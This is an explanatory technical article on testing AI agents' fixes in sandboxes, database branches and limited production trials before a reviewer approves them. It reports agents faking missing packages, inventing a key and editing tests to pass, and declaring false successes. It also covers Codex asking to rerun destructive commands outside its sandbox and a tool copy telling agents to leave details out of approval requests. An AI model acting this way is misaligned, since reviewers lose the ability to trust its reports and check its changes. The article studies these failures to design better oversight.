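The reduction would probably be smaller for the report job, because finding a faulty library requires access that a sandbox normally blocks. Even if the agent could install libraries inside the project folder and reach a test database without asking, each download would still need approval. Five trials would then need five approvals instead of fifteen, a reduction of 67%. Claude Code can remember permission to use a package source, which would reduce the five approvals to one.

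If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, this request goes through the normal approval process. Codex also asks for approval when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The reviewer then has to make a decision that the sandbox was supposed to avoid.

This happened to Codex in all 11 tasks with hidden damage. The sandbox blocked the command, and Codex asked for permission to run it outside the sandbox so that it could finish the task. The request showed the command but not the files it would destroy. Approving the request would have let a harmful command run without the sandbox's protection.

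Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether. In 41 of the 290 public reports they collected, the sandbox did not suit the work, for example because it blocked tests or builds.

An operator can disable these retries in Claude Code. A blocked command then stays blocked unless the operator has listed it among the commands that always run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox. Listing it would let the agent create its own containers, but Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control channel effectively gives access to the host machine. It is safer for the operator to create the container and run the agent inside it.

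The operator should also decide what happens if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. It can be set to stop instead, which is better for an agent that works at night with nobody there to read the warning.

When the sandbox blocks a legitimate command, the operator can often allow only the folder or package source it needs. If the command needs much wider access, the agent can run it in a container or another scratch copy. Rerunning a blocked installation outside the sandbox on the production server would be an untested change to the live system, even if the agent called it a trial.

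## Testing changes to databases and running services

A scratch copy of the report server is enough for testing a library, but some fixes involve the orders database, which is much harder to copy. Years of orders may take up hundreds of gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for a library. Customers also keep placing orders during the copying, so a plain file copy that takes twenty minutes could include an order without its payment. The database holds names and addresses that the agent may have no reason to see. Testing on the live database instead can slow down or block the other programs that use it.

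Running services keep part of their state in memory and in open connections. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a Python program to try out different table designs. If the agent copies only the database, the program still has the old table descriptions in memory. If it copies only the program, the copy is still connected to the real database, and the trial changes live data.

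### Database branching

A database branch shares all unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so creating one takes little space even when the database is large. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) compares several ways to implement branches. Xata and TigerData share blocks of storage underneath the database and copy a block when a branch changes it. Neon keeps a log of every change to a PostgreSQL database. Its branches share the log up to the point where they split, and each then continues with its own. Dolt stores tables in a tree of small pieces, and a new branch is a pointer to the top of the tree.

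A transaction also keeps changes provisional, but it is a poor substitute for a branch. While it stays open, the database can't clean up old row versions, and an agent can't leave one trial, work on another and then return to the first. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a whole database quickly on some file systems, but only while nobody is connected to the original, so the operator of a busy production database would have to clone a restored backup instead.

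### Testing two indexes and a table change

Suppose the report job no longer crashes, but its query for the day's orders takes four minutes and slows down the invoicing program. The agent has three ideas for fixing this. The first is to add an index on the order date. An index is a sorted list that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. The second is to add a larger index that also holds every column the report needs. The third is to split the orders table into one part per month.

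The agent creates three branches of the 200-gigabyte database from the same starting point. It measures the unchanged database on one branch, then makes one change on each of the three. The figures in this example are invented.

| Version | Report query | Adding 1,000 orders | New data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 240 seconds | 2.0 seconds | None |
| Index on the date | 9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 1 GB |
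| Larger index | 4 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 6 GB |
| Table split by month | 7 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 40 GB |

The agent keeps the index on the date. The larger index would save another five seconds a night but make adding orders 30% slower all day, and splitting the table would mean rewriting 40 gigabytes on the production server.

Three full copies would have taken 600 gigabytes, while the branches took 47. Most of those 47 gigabytes came from the branch that split the table, because it rewrote every row and could share little data with the original.

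The agent should run each query several times, since the first run may be slow while data loads from disk. If the branches share a server, the agent should time them one after another. When Ang and colleagues read from several Dolt branches at once, total speed stopped rising at four branches.

Neon can't merge a branch into its parent, so keeping an index created on a branch means running the same command on production. In an example that Neon publishes, Claude Code adds a column on a temporary branch, tests it there and asks the user before changing production. But a copy of Neon's code on Glama, a directory of agent tools, contains instructions for the agent to leave SQL statements, default values and index types out of the request. A reviewer who wants to compare indexes would have to ask for those details.

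### A proposal for databases built for agents

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley-led proposal, argues that databases should adapt to the way agents explore. It reports that agents using Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and returned to an earlier state 50 times as often.

An agent would send the database a "probe", which combines queries with a plain-language note about its goal and how exact the answer must be. The database could then give a rough answer early in the search, or skip a query that would add nothing. It could also return hints, such as a note that a column contains full state names when the agent has searched for "CA". A shared memory would store what earlier agents had learned about the data. To let agents test changes, the database would support thousands of nearly identical branches and quickly discard all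 but one.

Small experiments support parts of the idea. When a language model attempted each database question 50 times, often less than 10–20% of the steps in its queries were distinct, so the database could have reused much of the work. In another test, hints from human experts cut the average number of queries per task from 12.67 to 10.38. Liu and colleagues had not built the complete system, and much of their design concerns reading data, which usually needs no approval.

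Rough answers could also hinder a repair. If a single malformed date causes the crash, a summary based on a sample of the orders will probably miss it. The shared memory could go out of date too. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent might rely on an old note about where the sales data is and overlook tables added later.

### What stopped the databases in BranchBench

BranchBench tests whether existing databases can support this kind of exploration. In each of its five workloads, an agent repeatedly creates a branch, changes it and evaluates the result:

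- Software development changes tables, fills in data and runs tests.
- Failure reproduction replays past transactions to find the one that causes an error.
- Data cleaning compares ways of repairing bad records.
- Tree search builds up many possible plans, such as which warehouse should fill each order, and extends the promising ones.
- Simulation plays out 1,000 random futures, such as a month of orders, and combines the results.

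Ang and colleagues tested Neon, Xata, TigerData, Dolt and PostgreSQL, with a limit of two hours per workload. They tried PostgreSQL both with cloned databases and with transactions. None completed all five workloads, but Neon and Dolt got far enough to compare in detail.

| Workload | Steps planned | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
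| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at a time, because each one gets its own computing resources. Dolt created branches about 25 times as fast, but its reads slowed down as branches and changes accumulated. TigerData completed only the failure reproduction workload, partly because its service limited the number of requests. Xata's staff switched off the researchers' access during the experiments. PostgreSQL completed the failure reproduction and simulation workloads with either cloning or transactions, but open connections blocked cloning in the other workloads, and transactions could not keep several branches available at once.

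Two systems have since finished all five of the benchmark's workloads within the same time limit, in tests that Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026) ran in September and reported in *Chronos*. One was Chronos itself, which the researchers built to add branching to existing databases. The other used PostgreSQL clones on a file system called Btrfs, and was far slower than Chronos at tree search.

### When three branches are enough

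An agent that needs three branches avoids most of these problems, because three is well below Neon's limit and Dolt's reads were slowest in workloads with hundreds of branches. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a summary by the team behind BranchBench, acknowledges that many agents still work much as a person would with one test branch, and that production workloads do not yet fully stress these databases.

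Reproducing a failure is the workload most like the report job. Suppose one of the day's 1,000 orders causes the crash. The agent can load the first 500 into a fresh branch and run the job. If the job crashes, the bad order is among those 500; if not, it is in the other 500. Halving the range each time finds the order in about ten trials. If each trial needed three five-minute approvals, the agent would wait 150 minutes, but on branches it could run all ten without asking for approval.

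For a repair this small, the agent needs a branch that behaves like production more than it needs the ability to create a thousand branches. BranchBench doesn't test whether branches behave like production, because nobody else used the databases during the experiments. It also can't show whether trials slow down a production database that shares storage with its branches.

### How a copy can mislead

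A change can succeed in a copy and fail in production, or the reverse. The agent should look for differences between the two environments before trusting the result of a trial.

| Difference | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Less data | The old and new versions are both fast | Compare row counts and the steps the database takes to run the query |
| No real traffic | Nothing ever waits for a lock | Replay recorded requests while making the change |
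| Different permissions | The job runs only under an administrator's account | Use an account with the same permissions as the production job |
| Missing outside services | Every outside request succeeds instantly | Make the test services slow down, refuse requests and fail |
| Stale contents | The newest order is older than the crash | Compare the latest timestamps and make a new branch |

A full-sized branch can reliably show how long a change would take in production only if it runs the same database software as production. When Ang and colleagues added a column with a default value, Dolt wrote the value into every existing row, while PostgreSQL recorded it once. A test on Dolt could therefore make the change look much slower than it would be on a PostgreSQL server. Chronos uses the existing database software but can't yet enforce all of the database's rules about valid data, so a branch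 might accept a change that production would reject.

Altering a table can lock it. A two-minute lock delays nobody in a copy with no other users, but in production it could hold up every new order. In another example from Neon, the agent checks the structure of a new column and looks at a few rows, which confirms that the column exists but not that customers could have kept ordering while the agent added it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations*, recommends instructing the agent to flag changes to tables with more than a million rows, so that an operator can use tools that make such changes gradually.

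Outside services are hard to copy because another company may run them. *Agentic Data Environments* suggests replaying recorded responses or asking providers to offer versioned interfaces. Recordings work well when the repaired job sends the same requests as before, but they don't include responses to new requests.

Stale data often requires a new branch, but not always. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a preview of a database that runs in a web browser and can move a branch's starting point to the latest data while keeping the branch's changes. But newer data can hide a fault. If somebody corrected the malformed order after the crash, the job would finish on a new branch without any repair. The agent therefore needs the database as it was that night to reproduce the crash, and both that version and current data to test the repair.

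### Masking personal data

Masking replaces names, addresses and similar data with invented values, which reduces the risk of exposing customers' details. The operator should mask the data before giving the agent access, because an agent that does the masking itself has to read the original data first.

The invented values must still work in the trial. If customer 512 becomes customer 907 in the orders table, the payments table needs the same change, or the report will omit that customer's payments. The replacements should also keep the original lengths, formats and gaps. A masking tool that turns every date into a valid one would remove the cause of the crash, and the agent might credit the library it was testing with the fix.

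If the fault seems to depend on a masked value, a person or a trusted program can test the original data and tell the agent only the result, for example that three dates have no year. This gives the agent a clue without revealing whose orders they are.

Masking also uses storage, because each branch stores the rows that masking changes. If masking rewrites 10 gigabytes, doing it separately on three branches adds 30 gigabytes. It is better to mask one branch and create the three trial branches from it.

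The operator must make sure the agent can't reach the original values through the branch's history. Dolt, for instance, keeps the full history of its data even after somebody deletes a branch, so masking a Dolt branch may leave the real names in an earlier version. Exporting the masked data to a new database avoids this. Masked records can still identify people. An unusual order on a known date may be enough, and staff notes may contain names or phone numbers that a masking tool misses.

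### Questions only production can answer

Some faults appear only under real load. Suppose the company's order website uses the same new database driver as the report job. At busy times, the website holds 60 connections with the old driver and would hold 120 with the new one, but the database allows only 100. A test with one user would never reach the limit, and a simulated crowd would reveal the problem only if it behaved enough like real customers.

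Rare faults are also difficult to reproduce because a test may send too few requests to trigger them. If one request in 10,000 fails, a test with 500 requests has only about a 5% chance of triggering the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests. A website that handles 12,000 requests an hour could pass the 500-request test and still fail about once an hour.

When a question like this matters, the operator can allow a limited trial in production. Reliability engineers have long tested new software this way and call it a canary release. The new version serves a small share of the traffic for a limited time, while a monitoring program checks for stop conditions, such as too many errors. If one is met, traffic automatically returns to the old version.

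For the website, the agent might ask to send 5% of requests to the new driver for 30 minutes, a total of 300 requests. If all of them failed and the monitor took two minutes to react, about 20 customers would see an error. If the monitor broke, the time limit would still cap failures at 300. A reviewer can weigh those numbers without knowing whether the driver works, which is what the trial is meant to test.

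A trial this small can detect only large problems. Suppose 0.5% of requests normally fail and the monitor stops the trial at the third error. The monitor would stop a healthy version 19% of the time, and 42% of the time it would miss a version that fails twice as often. A longer trial is more accurate but exposes more customers to a possible fault. Catching the one-in-10,000 fault with 95% probability would take 50 hours if the new version handled 5% of requests.

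The trial could also fail to reveal the problem with the connection limit. With 5% of traffic on the new driver, the website would hold 63 connections, and it would not reach 100 until the share passed two thirds. The agent could find the problem much earlier by measuring connections per request instead of waiting for errors. It could also raise the share in stages, with a check before each increase.

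A new version that handles only 5% of requests can still write bad data that everyone reads, and switching back to the old version won't remove that data. The new index can't be limited to 5% of customers, because it belongs to the whole table. PostgreSQL can build an index without blocking writes. The operator can also build it at a quiet time, cancel the work if it blocks other requests for more than two seconds, and remove the index if adding orders becomes much slower. Splitting the orders table can't be undone as easily, so it is a poor candidate for a production trial.

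### One approval for the whole trial

The reviewer can approve all of this at once. For the website, the approval would cover the exact version of the driver, the 5% share, the 30-minute limit, the stop condition and the return to the old version. The agent could end the trial early without asking, but it would need a new approval to run it past 30 minutes or raise the share above 5%. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the monitor, since a mistaken agent might decide the errors were harmless.

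In Azure SRE Agent's review mode, an administrator approves each infrastructure change separately. If the agent moved traffic for a trial and had to move it back itself, the reversal could wait for a second approval while customers saw errors. The operator should therefore have a separate deployment program reverse the change, and should test that reversal before the trial begins.

Microsoft recommends review mode, in which a person approves the agent's actions, for production incidents, and autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without asking, for test environments. It suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where people consistently approve them. This relies on the agent's record with similar problems, whereas a bounded trial limits the damage even when the problem is new.

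The operator also has to check which mode applies, because the agent itself starts in review mode but each new incident response plan defaults to autonomous mode. Restricting the agent's permissions adds some protection, but the agent can ask a user for temporary access when it lacks a permission. A user who grants it during a trial may remove the limit that made the trial safe to approve.

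## Running the trials and checking that a success is real

An agent with a disposable copy can run as many trials as its operator will pay for. The best measurements of how agents use this freedom come from automated setup of software projects, the task in *EnvBench*, where nobody approves individual commands. Agents that learn from failed installations get much further than tools that only read the code, but they also report many false successes.

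### Keeping the commands that worked

The agent in *Repo2Run* (2025) prepares Python projects for testing. Its harness takes a snapshot of the container before running any command that may change it. If the command ends in an error, the harness restores the snapshot, and the model reads the error and chooses another command. If the command finishes normally, the harness keeps the new state and records the command. Once the project seems ready for testing, the harness turns the recorded commands into a Dockerfile, a recipe from which Docker can build an image. It then builds the image from scratch to check that the recipe works.

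This removes much of the residue described earlier. A command that fails halfway leaves nothing behind in the container and doesn't appear in the recipe. *An LLM-based Agent for Reliable Docker Environment Configuration* (2025), the first version of the same paper, calls this residue "pollution".

Repo2Run succeeded with 86.0% of 420 projects, compared with 6.0% for pipreqs, a tool that lists the packages a project needs by reading its code. The comparison is a little unfair because pipreqs can't install a missing system library or choose a version of Python. Comparing Repo2Run with a language model that gets only one attempt better shows what the trials add. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 22.1% success rate for such a model on Repo2Run's benchmark.

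The successful setups took 75.5 actions and 29 minutes on average. Five-minute approvals for half of those actions would have added more than three hours.

But a project can meet Repo2Run's definition of success even if all its tests would fail. Matter (2026) points out in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, that Repo2Run only checks whether a testing program can load the test files and list the tests in them, without running the tests. For the report job, this would be like checking that the program's files load without having it read any orders.

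Undoing failed commands contributed surprisingly little to Repo2Run's results. Without the rollback, it still prepared 83.6% of the projects. Without the component that turns the recorded commands into a recipe, it prepared 13.8%.

### Going back far enough

Repo2Run undoes a command only if it ends in an error, but a command can finish normally and still be the wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent setting up a project called DataHub installs version 17 of Node, a program for running JavaScript that DataHub's web interface depends on. The installation finishes without an error, but version 17 no longer supports an old method that the interface uses, and the interface fails to start seven commands later. Undoing the last command leaves the wrong version in place, while starting again discards the earlier correct steps.

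HerAgent, Li and colleagues' system, divides the setup into blocks, such as installing system packages, choosing a version of the programming language and installing the project's libraries. Each block ends with a quick check, and HerAgent takes a snapshot if the block passes. When a block fails, HerAgent first tries to repair it. If an earlier block seems to have caused the failure, it returns to the snapshot before that block and redoes the setup from there. For DataHub, it would keep the system packages and go back to just before it installed Node.

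HerAgent accepts a repair only after writing it into the block's script and rerunning the script from the previous snapshot. At the end, it reruns every block in a clean container. Li and colleagues changed or removed each part to test its value, using GPT-5.4 on 54 projects.

| Version | Projects set up |
|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 90.7% |
| One command at a time, with repairs written into the script | 77.8% |
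| One command at a time, with rollback after a failure | 53.7% |
| Eight blocks with arbitrary boundaries | 48.1% |
| Whole script rewritten after each failure | 46.3% |
| Blocks, but repairs not written into the script | 25.9% |

The last version did worst because it often repaired the container without recording how. Together with Repo2Run's results, this suggests that accurately recording what worked matters more than undoing failed changes. An agent could easily make the same mistake with the report job. It might change a language setting in the copy while looking for the cause, without recording it, and then recommend a change to production that works only with that setting.

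HerAgent seldom had to return to an earlier block. It did so in 20 cases across four benchmarks and succeeded in 14 of them. Going back was slow, averaging as much as 38 minutes on one benchmark, because the agent had to redo everything after the faulty block.

HerAgent counts a project as a success if at least one of three runs worked. Individual rounds succeeded on 68.5% to 75.9% of the same 54 projects, which is closer to what an operator should expect from a single run. When both used the same model, HerAgent succeeded only slightly more often than Repo2Run (87.1% against 86.0%), but it spent $0.42 per project on the model, compared with $3.56 for Repo2Run.

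### Racing several routes

Both systems try one thing at a time and wait for each command to finish. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes SpecBuild, which uses parallel branches in two ways.

First, SpecBuild plans two to five different routes to a working setup and starts them all at once. The routes might begin from different images or use different versions of the programming language. SpecBuild plans them together so that a wrong assumption in one is unlikely to ruin the others. It takes the result of the first route whose agent declares the setup finished and cancels the rest.

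Second, SpecBuild prepares repairs while slow commands are running. Before an installation or compilation starts, a language model predicts how it might fail and suggests a fix. One branch runs the original command, and another applies the fix and then runs the same command. If the original fails and the repaired branch succeeds, SpecBuild continues from the repaired one. Otherwise it discards the repair.

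Shi and colleagues tested SpecBuild on 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine programming languages. A setup counted as correct only if tests for a known bug failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. This check is much stricter than listing the tests. The table compares SpecBuild with MEnvAgent, which reuses setups from earlier projects and was the most successful of the other systems.

| Model | System | Success rate | Minutes per task | Model fees per task |
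|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MEnvAgent | 24.5% | 48.0 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SpecBuild | 30.8% | 28.0 | $0.05 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MEnvAgent | 26.7% | 49.4 | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | SpecBuild | 38.0% | 33.6 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | MEnvAgent | 46.4% | 26.8 | $0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | SpecBuild | 58.4% | 20.8 | $3.12 |

SpecBuild raised the success rate by 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points and took 22.4% to 41.6% less time. With GPT-5.5, its fees were more than three times as high. Those fees don't include the extra computers needed to run several containers at once, so the full cost was higher.

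Most of the improvement came from the parallel routes. With DeepSeek's model, a version that tried one route at a time succeeded on 22.2% of tasks and took 57.4 minutes. Trying routes in parallel raised success to 29.9% and cut the time to 32.7 minutes. Preparing repairs in advance raised the success rate by another 0.9 percentage points and saved almost five more minutes. Together, the two features more than tripled the model fees, from 1.4 to 4.8 cents per task.

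Spending more money without planning different routes helped much less. An agent with a larger budget but only one route reached 25.1% and took 81.3 minutes. Five independent agents working in parallel reached 24.8%, perhaps because they tended to try similar things. Three planned routes gave most of the benefit, and SpecBuild's planner chose an average of 2.87.

One task involved frostdb, a database written in the Go programming language, but the container lacked the tools to compile Go. An agent working in sequence took 19.3 minutes to fail for this reason and another 9.1 minutes to rerun the setup with Go installed, about 28.5 minutes in total. SpecBuild predicted that Go would be missing, prepared a branch that installed it, and finished in 11.4 minutes.

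The prepared repair can't easily explain all 17 minutes saved, since the second attempt took only nine. SpecBuild finished before the sequential agent had completed its first attempt. The rest of the difference may come from stopping the failed attempt earlier, a faster route or ordinary variation between runs.

In the earlier estimate for the report job, running trials in parallel saved only about six minutes because each trial took two minutes. It saves more time when a single installation takes twenty minutes.

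Racing makes diagnosis less reliable, because SpecBuild keeps any repair that works, even if the guess behind it was wrong. This rarely matters in an environment used only for testing. But before changing a production server, the agent should remove each part of the repair in turn and see whether the crash returns.

A branch that stops too early can also win the race and cancel one that would have worked. With GPT-5.5, SpecBuild submitted a setup for 74.9% of the tasks but a correct one for only 58.4%, so about one submission in five was wrong. With the other two models, about one in three was wrong.

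### How weak tests mislead a search

An imperfect test is more likely to let a wrong fix through in a long search than in a single trial. Suppose again that one guess in five is right, that the right fix always passes the test, and that one wrong fix in ten also passes. In each trial, the chance of a correct pass is 0.2 and the chance of a false pass is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The agent stops at the first pass, so 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or about 29%, of the fixes it reports are wrong. If only one guess in twenty is right, about two thirds of the reported fixes are wrong.

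False successes are a bigger problem if none of the agent's guesses is right. If each wrong guess has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 will pass. An agent that can run trials without approval can continue until one passes, but when every trial needs approval, someone may lose patience first.

Repeating the test helps catch a wrong fix that passed by luck, for example because the crash is intermittent. It doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, because the same wrong fix will pass every time.

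Tests for software setup are often weak in this second way. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ran several setup tools on 100 Python projects and compared each tool's own measure of success with an independent check. The gap was largest for the tool from *EnvBench*, which measures success with a program that looks for missing packages without running any code. By that measure, 90% of its setups succeeded, but only 38% passed when a checker tried to import the packages inside the container.

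A package can fail to load even when all its files are present. Li and colleagues give the example of a Python package for playing sound that was installed correctly but needed a system library the machine didn't have.

Language models also did the independent check. A "prosecutor" agent looks for evidence that the setup is faulty, and a "judge" agent runs its own commands to confirm or reject each reported fault. By this standard, SetupX, the researchers' own agent, set up 92% of the projects and Claude Code 73%, with the same underlying model. The ranking is somewhat suspect because the researchers designed both the winning agent and the procedure that judged it. The gap between 90% and 38% is more convincing because whether a package loads is less open to interpretation.

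### Stopping too early

Agents that write their own tests often choose ones that are too easy. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to set up software published with 51 research papers, each on a new virtual machine. A hidden test then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks and the worst, GPT-5.4-Mini, on 7.8%.

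Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent decided to stop rather than because it ran out of time or steps. The agent reported success in 60 of those cases and partial success in another 32.

The stronger models did test their work. In all 32 failed runs where GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini-3.1-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped early, the agent had first run some real part of the software, but it had tested the wrong part or too little. In one task, the paper's method adapts a language model to new work. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's own library, tried it on a toy model and declared success. The hidden test, which trains the actual language model for three steps, failed at once because a package that the toy example didn't need was missing.

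The agents weren't entirely to blame, since their instructions asked them to run a simple test and they couldn't see the hidden one. But a generic check for crashes, compilation errors and missing packages missed more than half of all the failures (54.7%), and only the test written for each project caught them.

After a command failed, agents read the logs or changed the command 52.9% of the time in successful runs, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. In failed runs they more often waited or tried again, and an agent that repeats the same trial gains little from being able to run trials freely.

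### Faking a missing package

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. Suppose the company's approved package source doesn't have the old spreadsheet library. An agent told to make the report job finish could write its own small library with the same name, which accepts the data and saves an empty file. The job would finish without an error, and the managers would receive a blank spreadsheet.

Matter tested whether agents do this. He created four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. For example, one package was on a private server that required a password, and another was available only inside a company's network. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests, so every pass meant the agent had cheated.

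SetupX cheated in all 16 runs when its instructions had no rule against it. Matter then changed the instructions to prohibit stand-ins and told the agent that the correct outcome was to report that setup was impossible. SetupX still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. All of these runs used Qwen3.5-Plus.

The rule worked no better in the project's own documentation, where 21 of 24 runs cheated, partly because many agents never opened the file. In a later comparison, the agent saw the documentation at the start, and all 12 runs with the rule in the instructions cheated, so the rule's apparent benefit in the first experiment may not be reliable.

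Some agents cited the rule and then broke it. One wrote that it should report failure, then decided that writing the package was "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". Such text may not reveal why the agent acted as it did, but it shows that the agent had received the rule.

Matter removed publicly available parts from three real projects, and SetupX found and restored them without cheating. In a fourth project, he added a test that needed an unavailable secret key. SetupX looked for the key and tried to guess it, then cheated by inventing one and changing the test to expect it.

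Repo2Run and SetupX usually recorded the faked setups as successes. Repo2Run doesn't run the tests. SetupX has separate agents for checking, but they evidently didn't treat a home-made package as a fault.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Matter next built a simpler agent to find out what would prevent the cheating. He tested it with two models on two impossible projects, running each project eight times. The table shows how many of the 16 runs cheated.

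| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a ban on stand-ins added to the policy | 2 | 0 |
| A direct ban on stand-ins in the instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The direct ban and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

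Neither model used the reporting tool until the instructions or the policy gave them a reason to. The general policy was too vague, since it never mentioned replacing a package. A direct ban stopped most of the cheating, but in the 13 runs where Qwen didn't cheat, it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When Qwen also had a tool that ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs and reached the limit in one.

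Having a way to stop didn't lead agents to give up on a third project, which was solvable. They set it up correctly in every run and never reported it as impossible. But the project came with a documented solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would give up on a hard but solvable task.

The samples are small, so although no cheating occurred in 16 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in six. All the runs also come from the same two projects, and the results for the combined measures did not differ significantly from those for the direct ban alone. But Matter cites larger experiments with similar results. In Francesca Gomez's experiment on eight models, cheating on coding tasks fell from 23.6% to 5.3% when agents had both a policy and a way to report problems.

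The remedy didn't transfer easily to the other two systems, which Matter tested only with Qwen. When he added the ban and the reporting option to SetupX's existing text commands, the agent still cheated in 7 of 16 runs, compared with 15 before. It didn't cheat in any run once it could choose every action, including the report, through the model's built-in format for tool calls.

Cheating was harder to eliminate in Repo2Run. The agent cheated in all 16 runs with the text commands and in 13 with proper tool calls. Repo2Run's instructions strongly emphasize passing the tests, and its harness repeats the point after every step. Cheating fell to zero only after Matter replaced those instructions and removed the reminder. He made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one was responsible. An earlier experiment with his own agent suggests that mild rewording isn't enough. Asking the agent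 to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, had no effect in 24 runs on the impossible projects.

### Telling a repair from a stand-in

A ban on stand-ins can also prevent legitimate repairs. *DeployBench* includes a storage system from 2011 that used features since removed from one of its libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that connects the old calls to their modern equivalents, and changed eight other files to match. The storage system then worked and passed the hidden test. Under Matter's rule, which also prohibits reimplementing a missing dependency, an agent might have refused to make this repair.

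A replacement should do what the original did. The 52-line file does this by passing each call to a real function, but the fake spreadsheet library would discard the data. Many cases are less clear. For example, an agent might write its own spreadsheet library that handles this report correctly but fails on the first order in a foreign currency. The agent should therefore tell the reviewer that it has replaced something and leave the decision to them.

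### A checklist for a real success

Before treating a successful trial as a solution, the operator should check four things.

1. Someone fixed the test before the search began, and the agent can't change it. The test should fail in an unrepaired copy, or it isn't detecting the fault. For the report job, "the program finishes" is too weak. A better test would require the spreadsheet to contain every order from the night of the crash, with totals that match the database. It could also rerun the last night before the update and compare the result with the report the managers received.
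2. The fix works in a clean rebuild. An automated program should create a new copy of the server, apply only the recorded changes and run the test again. This exposes forgotten settings and residue from failed trials. It takes a few minutes for the report job and needs no further approval if the earlier limits still apply.
3. Nothing has taken the place of a real component. A clean rebuild won't reveal a stand-in if the recipe includes the command that creates it. The operator can compare the installed packages with the originals in the approved source, and check that each library loads from its usual folder. Any file the agent wrote or edited needs a closer look, especially if it has the same name as a library, changes a test or hides an error.
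4. The agent was free to report failure. Its instructions should say that an honest report is an acceptable result, name the shortcuts that are not allowed, and provide a tool that ends the run. The operator can try this beforehand by asking for a library that doesn't exist. An agent that reports the problem may still cheat on another task, but one that returns a working spreadsheet isn't ready to repair the report job.

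## Reviewing the result and applying it to production

A repair can pass all four checks and still exist only in the scratch copy. Moving it to the production server takes seven steps:

1. The agent writes the repair down as a short recipe.
2. An automated program builds a clean copy from the recipe and repeats the test.
3. The reviewer receives the proposed difference and the evidence for it.
4. Once the reviewer approves, a deployment program checks whether production has changed since the trials began.
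5. If nothing relevant has changed, the deployment program applies the recipe.
6. A monitor watches every program that the change could affect.
7. If something goes wrong, the deployment program runs a reversal that somebody has already tested.

The agent never needs permission to change production itself.

### Writing the recipe

Copying the whole scratch environment over the production server would be quicker, but it would also copy the settings that made the environment safe for trials. The report server would then send its email to the test mailbox and read orders from the test database. The copy would also overwrite any changes people had made to production in the meantime.

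A recipe contains only what the repair needs. For a library, it can be a pinned version (an exact version number in the project's list of packages), and for a container, a build file such as a Dockerfile. For a database, it is usually a migration script with the commands that alter the tables, such as the command that adds an index on the order date.

Suppose the report job needs version 3.9 of the spreadsheet library instead of 4.1, and version 3.9 requires version 2.1 of the table library instead of 2.2. The recipe is then two lines long. A reviewer can read both lines but probably not the hundreds of files they install. The recipe should also include a checksum for each package file, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so that the deployment program can confirm it is installing the files the agent tested.

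### A specimen review packet

The packet below finishes the example with invented details.

| Part | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Request | Install two older libraries on the live report server at 5 p.m. today. |
| Difference | Spreadsheet library from 4.1 to 3.9. Table library from 2.2 to 2.1, because the older spreadsheet library requires it. Nothing else changes. |
| Likely cause | Version 4.1 stops at dates without a year, and three orders from the night of the crash have such dates. Version 3.9 writes them as plain text. |
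| Failed trials | With no change, the job crashed as it did in production. It crashed on the same date with only the old database driver, and again with only the old table library. |
| Successful trial | With both changes, the job finished in a clean copy. The report contains all 1,000 orders and its totals match the database. The crash returned when the newer versions did. |
| Other programs | The invoicing program uses the same spreadsheet library. In the copy, it produced the same 200 invoices as last night. |
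| Not tested | The month-end invoicing run, delivery through the real mail server, and whether version 3.9 has security faults that 4.1 fixed. |
| Starting state | The server as it was at 9 a.m. today, with the orders from the night of the crash. |
| Watching | The report job at 11 p.m. and the invoicing program at 2 a.m. |
| Reversal | Reinstall 4.1 and 2.2 if the invoicing program fails. This took 40 seconds in the copy. It can't recall invoices or email already sent. |

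The failed trials show whether the table library alone would have been enough and how many attempts the search took. A pass on the fourth trial is better evidence that the fix works than a pass on the fortieth, because a weak test will eventually let a wrong fix through.

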